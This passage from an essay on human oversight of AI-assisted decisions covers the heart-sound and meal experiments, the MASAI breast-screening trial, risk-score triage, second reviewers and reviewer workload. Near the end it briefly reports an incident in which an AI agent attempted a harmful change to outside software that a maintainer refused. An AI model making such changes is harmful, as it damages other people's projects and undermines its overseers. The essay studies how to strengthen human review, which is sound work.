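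The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than a short wait. Participants tended to prefer the designs with which they caught fewer errors.

A later trial with doctors found no benefit from judging a case before seeing the AI's answer. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of them judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and the other half saw the answer first. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and zero.

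The share of correct final answers fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because the AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, 58% is also the share of AI errors that people caught. That share was 52% for those who judged first and 65% for the others. Each group had only 24 people, and the last block also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so the gap is weak evidence that making people judge first does harm, but it gives no sign that doing so helps.

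Participants who judged alone first were about equally accurate in their first answers throughout. They could still recognise an abnormal heart sound, but they gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the 96% figure made them doubt themselves. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

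The two experiments' results may differ because anyone can check a photo for a bowl of rice, while a doctor who is unsure about a murmur can only listen to the same recording again. If so, judging first should help reviewers who can verify which answer is right, but do little for those with only an uncertain impression. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

First judgements also help to monitor the system. Suppose doctors working alone are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is 90% accurate, their first answers will differ from it in 26% of cases. If its accuracy drops to 50%, they will differ in half. A hospital that pooled a few hundred cases would see the jump even if no single doctor noticed it.

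The main drawback of judging first is the time it takes, because the reviewer has to do the whole job for every case. An operator that adopted the system to save time could ask reviewers to judge first on only a random sample of cases. That would be enough for monitoring, but it would not protect the other cases.

### Sending people fewer and riskier cases

Four reviewers who cannot examine 5,000 decisions a day might still examine the 480 that matter most. The best test of this idea is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women.

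Two radiologists normally read each Swedish mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists read each one without the marks first. They were to call back every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

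The numbers below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026), and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
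| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed later | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 181 readings for each cancer found with AI, compared with 419 without it. They also found a higher share of invasive cancers with AI, so the overall increase does not come only from detecting early growths that might never have caused harm. Screening missed 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial achieved its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure.

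Part of the benefit may come from concentrating cancers in the group of mammograms that gets the most attention. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that, in earlier studies of the same AI, 87 to 90% of the cancers detected at screening had a risk score of 10. At the detection rate in MASAI, about one in 18 mammograms with that score would show cancer, compared with about one in 1,200 of the others. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so radiologists should do better when reading the high-risk group, but they may do worse when reading the rest.

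MASAI cannot separate the effect of sorting the images from the effect of marking suspicious spots. It also doesn't support clearing cases without human review, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

### Why a claims office is different

Sixteen radiologists read the images in the MASAI trial. Eleven read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, and all but two had over five years' experience. They had learned to read mammograms without the AI, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. A biopsy can show whether they were right to call a woman back, and cancers that appear later can show them what they missed.

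A claims clerk who approves a wrongful refusal rarely learns of the mistake, because most people do not appeal. A new clerk may also never have decided a claim without the software.

A risk score is harder to build for insurance claims than for mammograms. The developers of the AI in MASAI had more than 200,000 mammograms, with biopsy results for over 10,000 cancers. An insurer rarely has a comparable record of which refusals were wrong. If it trained a risk score on its reviewers' past overrides, the score would flag the kinds of errors reviewers already notice. A model given only the file would also miss some errors, such as the unpaid phone bill that belonged to someone else with a similar name.

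The value of selecting cases depends almost entirely on how good the score is. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 daily decisions are wrong, and a proper review catches 70% of the errors it covers:

| How the office picks 480 cases | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 10 | 7 |
| By a poor risk score | 20 | 14 |
| By a good risk score | 60 | 42 |

Even with the good score, 58 errors would get through. The office can check how good its score is by also reviewing a random sample of low-scoring cases. It should have a person review the decisions that could do the most damage, whatever their score, because a model can be confidently wrong about an irreversible action too. Plan approval for coding agents follows similar logic.

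### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations are easy to add, but reviewers may miss errors even when an explanation gives them the evidence they need. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Whenever the AI was wrong, the list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, which was visible in the photo. People still found that ingredient only 8% of the time.

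One version of the explanation also included the AI's confidence level whenever it was unsure, but this made no significant difference. Buçinca and colleagues think people rarely check each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which an explanation can improve just by being there.

This fits the experiment with innovation proposals, where written reasons made people defer more without improving their decisions. In the loan experiment, explanations prompted people to override the AI, but those explanations showed the bias directly, whereas people given the list of ingredients had to notice for themselves what was missing. A useful explanation should therefore show the reviewer what might be wrong. For a benefits decision, the software could display the income figure it used beside the payslip it came from, instead of a paragraph defending the result.

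A confidence score helps only if it is accurate, meaning that about nine in ten answers marked "90% confident" are correct. A score can become inaccurate without anyone noticing. Doctors in the heart-sound trial were told that the AI was 96% accurate, but that figure did not reflect its performance once it began to fail. Schlicker and colleagues still recommend that AI systems show uncertainty or explanations, though their trial did not test either.

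Operators can benefit more from a confidence score by using it to decide who reviews a case, much as MASAI used its risk score. The reviewer can then judge the case without seeing the score.

### A second reviewer who judges independently

A second reviewer can catch errors the first one missed, but this takes considerable extra work. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which a second reading of mammograms found 0.44 more cancers per thousand women, or one for about every 2,300 additional readings. The extra work may be well worth it when screening for cancer, but probably not when reviewing a disputed €20 refund.

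A second reviewer catches fewer errors if she knows what the first decided. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 9% of errors. If the second reviewer sees the first's approvals and accepts half of them without checking, both will miss 19.5%.

In the Swedish region where MASAI took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, but Germany requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Both groups in MASAI followed the Swedish practice, so the trial does not show whether radiologists would have found more cancers if the first assessment had been hidden.

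An AI can also serve as the independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than the usual two radiologists alone. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that one radiologist and the AI did about as well as two radiologists, with fewer false alarms.

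In this arrangement, other people take a fresh look at each disagreement. In the heart-sound trial, each doctor had to settle the disagreement alone, and many sided with the AI. To copy the screening arrangement, an office could have a clerk decide each case without seeing the model's answer, then send only the disagreements to another person.

Sending cases to a third person when the clerk and the model disagree protects well if their errors are unrelated, but it takes a lot of staff. If the clerk is right 80% of the time and the model is right 90% of the time, the third person would get 26% of cases. The clerk and the model would both be wrong in only 2% of cases, and those errors would go uncorrected.

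The clerk and the model often make related errors, however, because they read the same file. Staff at the Allegheny County hotline could correct wrong risk scores partly because they had heard the call. A reviewer of an agent's payments could open the supplier's original invoice instead of the agent's summary, and a benefits reviewer could phone the claimant. These checks take time, so they work best when the system selects few cases for review.

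### Changing the job

Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight has to be set up deliberately. An organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them time. Many operators instead add review to the duties of staff who already have a full workload.

Reviewers themselves dislike checking everything. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Each person had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak or focus on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear role and contact with other reviewers. The workshops show what reviewers find bearable, which matters if they must stay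 alert for years, but the study did not measure how many wrong grades the reviewers caught.

The most obvious way to help reviewers catch more errors is to cap their workload. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. At the software company where each reviewer's load doubled, most of the extra reviews were silent approvals. Both findings suggest that a cap would help, though neither study tested one.

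A cap also needs a rule for the cases above it. Those cases can wait, or the operator can let them through and record that nobody reviewed them. Without a rule, a manager will probably raise the cap as soon as a backlog builds.

Feedback should help reviewers learn which errors they miss. The result of an appeal may take months and go to a different department, but reviewers can be told immediately when they miss an error planted to test them. They also need to hear about correct results they rejected, or they may start objecting to anything doubtful.

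If reviewers have to write a reason whether they agree or disagree, agreeing is no longer quicker. The benefits clerk described earlier could handle 80 cases in eight hours if she corrected eight of them. If every decision took eight minutes, including a short written reason either way, she would handle 60. Her employer would lose a quarter of her output, but she would no longer fall behind by correcting a mistake.

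Reviewers who must give reasons may paste the same sentence into every case. Asking for a fact from the file, such as the date on a medical certificate, makes this harder. An employer could first require reasons from a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and compare how many deliberately planted errors each half catches. Shortening the override form might work just as well and would cost less.

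Reviewers also need protection when they stop a system. Everyone sees the delay but not the harm it prevented, so a cautious reviewer can seem obstructive. In a July 2026 incident involving the UK's AI Security Institute, an outside software maintainer refused an agent's harmful change. But an employee who stops her own company's agent may have to justify the lost time to the manager who wanted the work done. Her employer can protect her by not counting the lost time against her targets and by letting only someone outside her team restart the agent.
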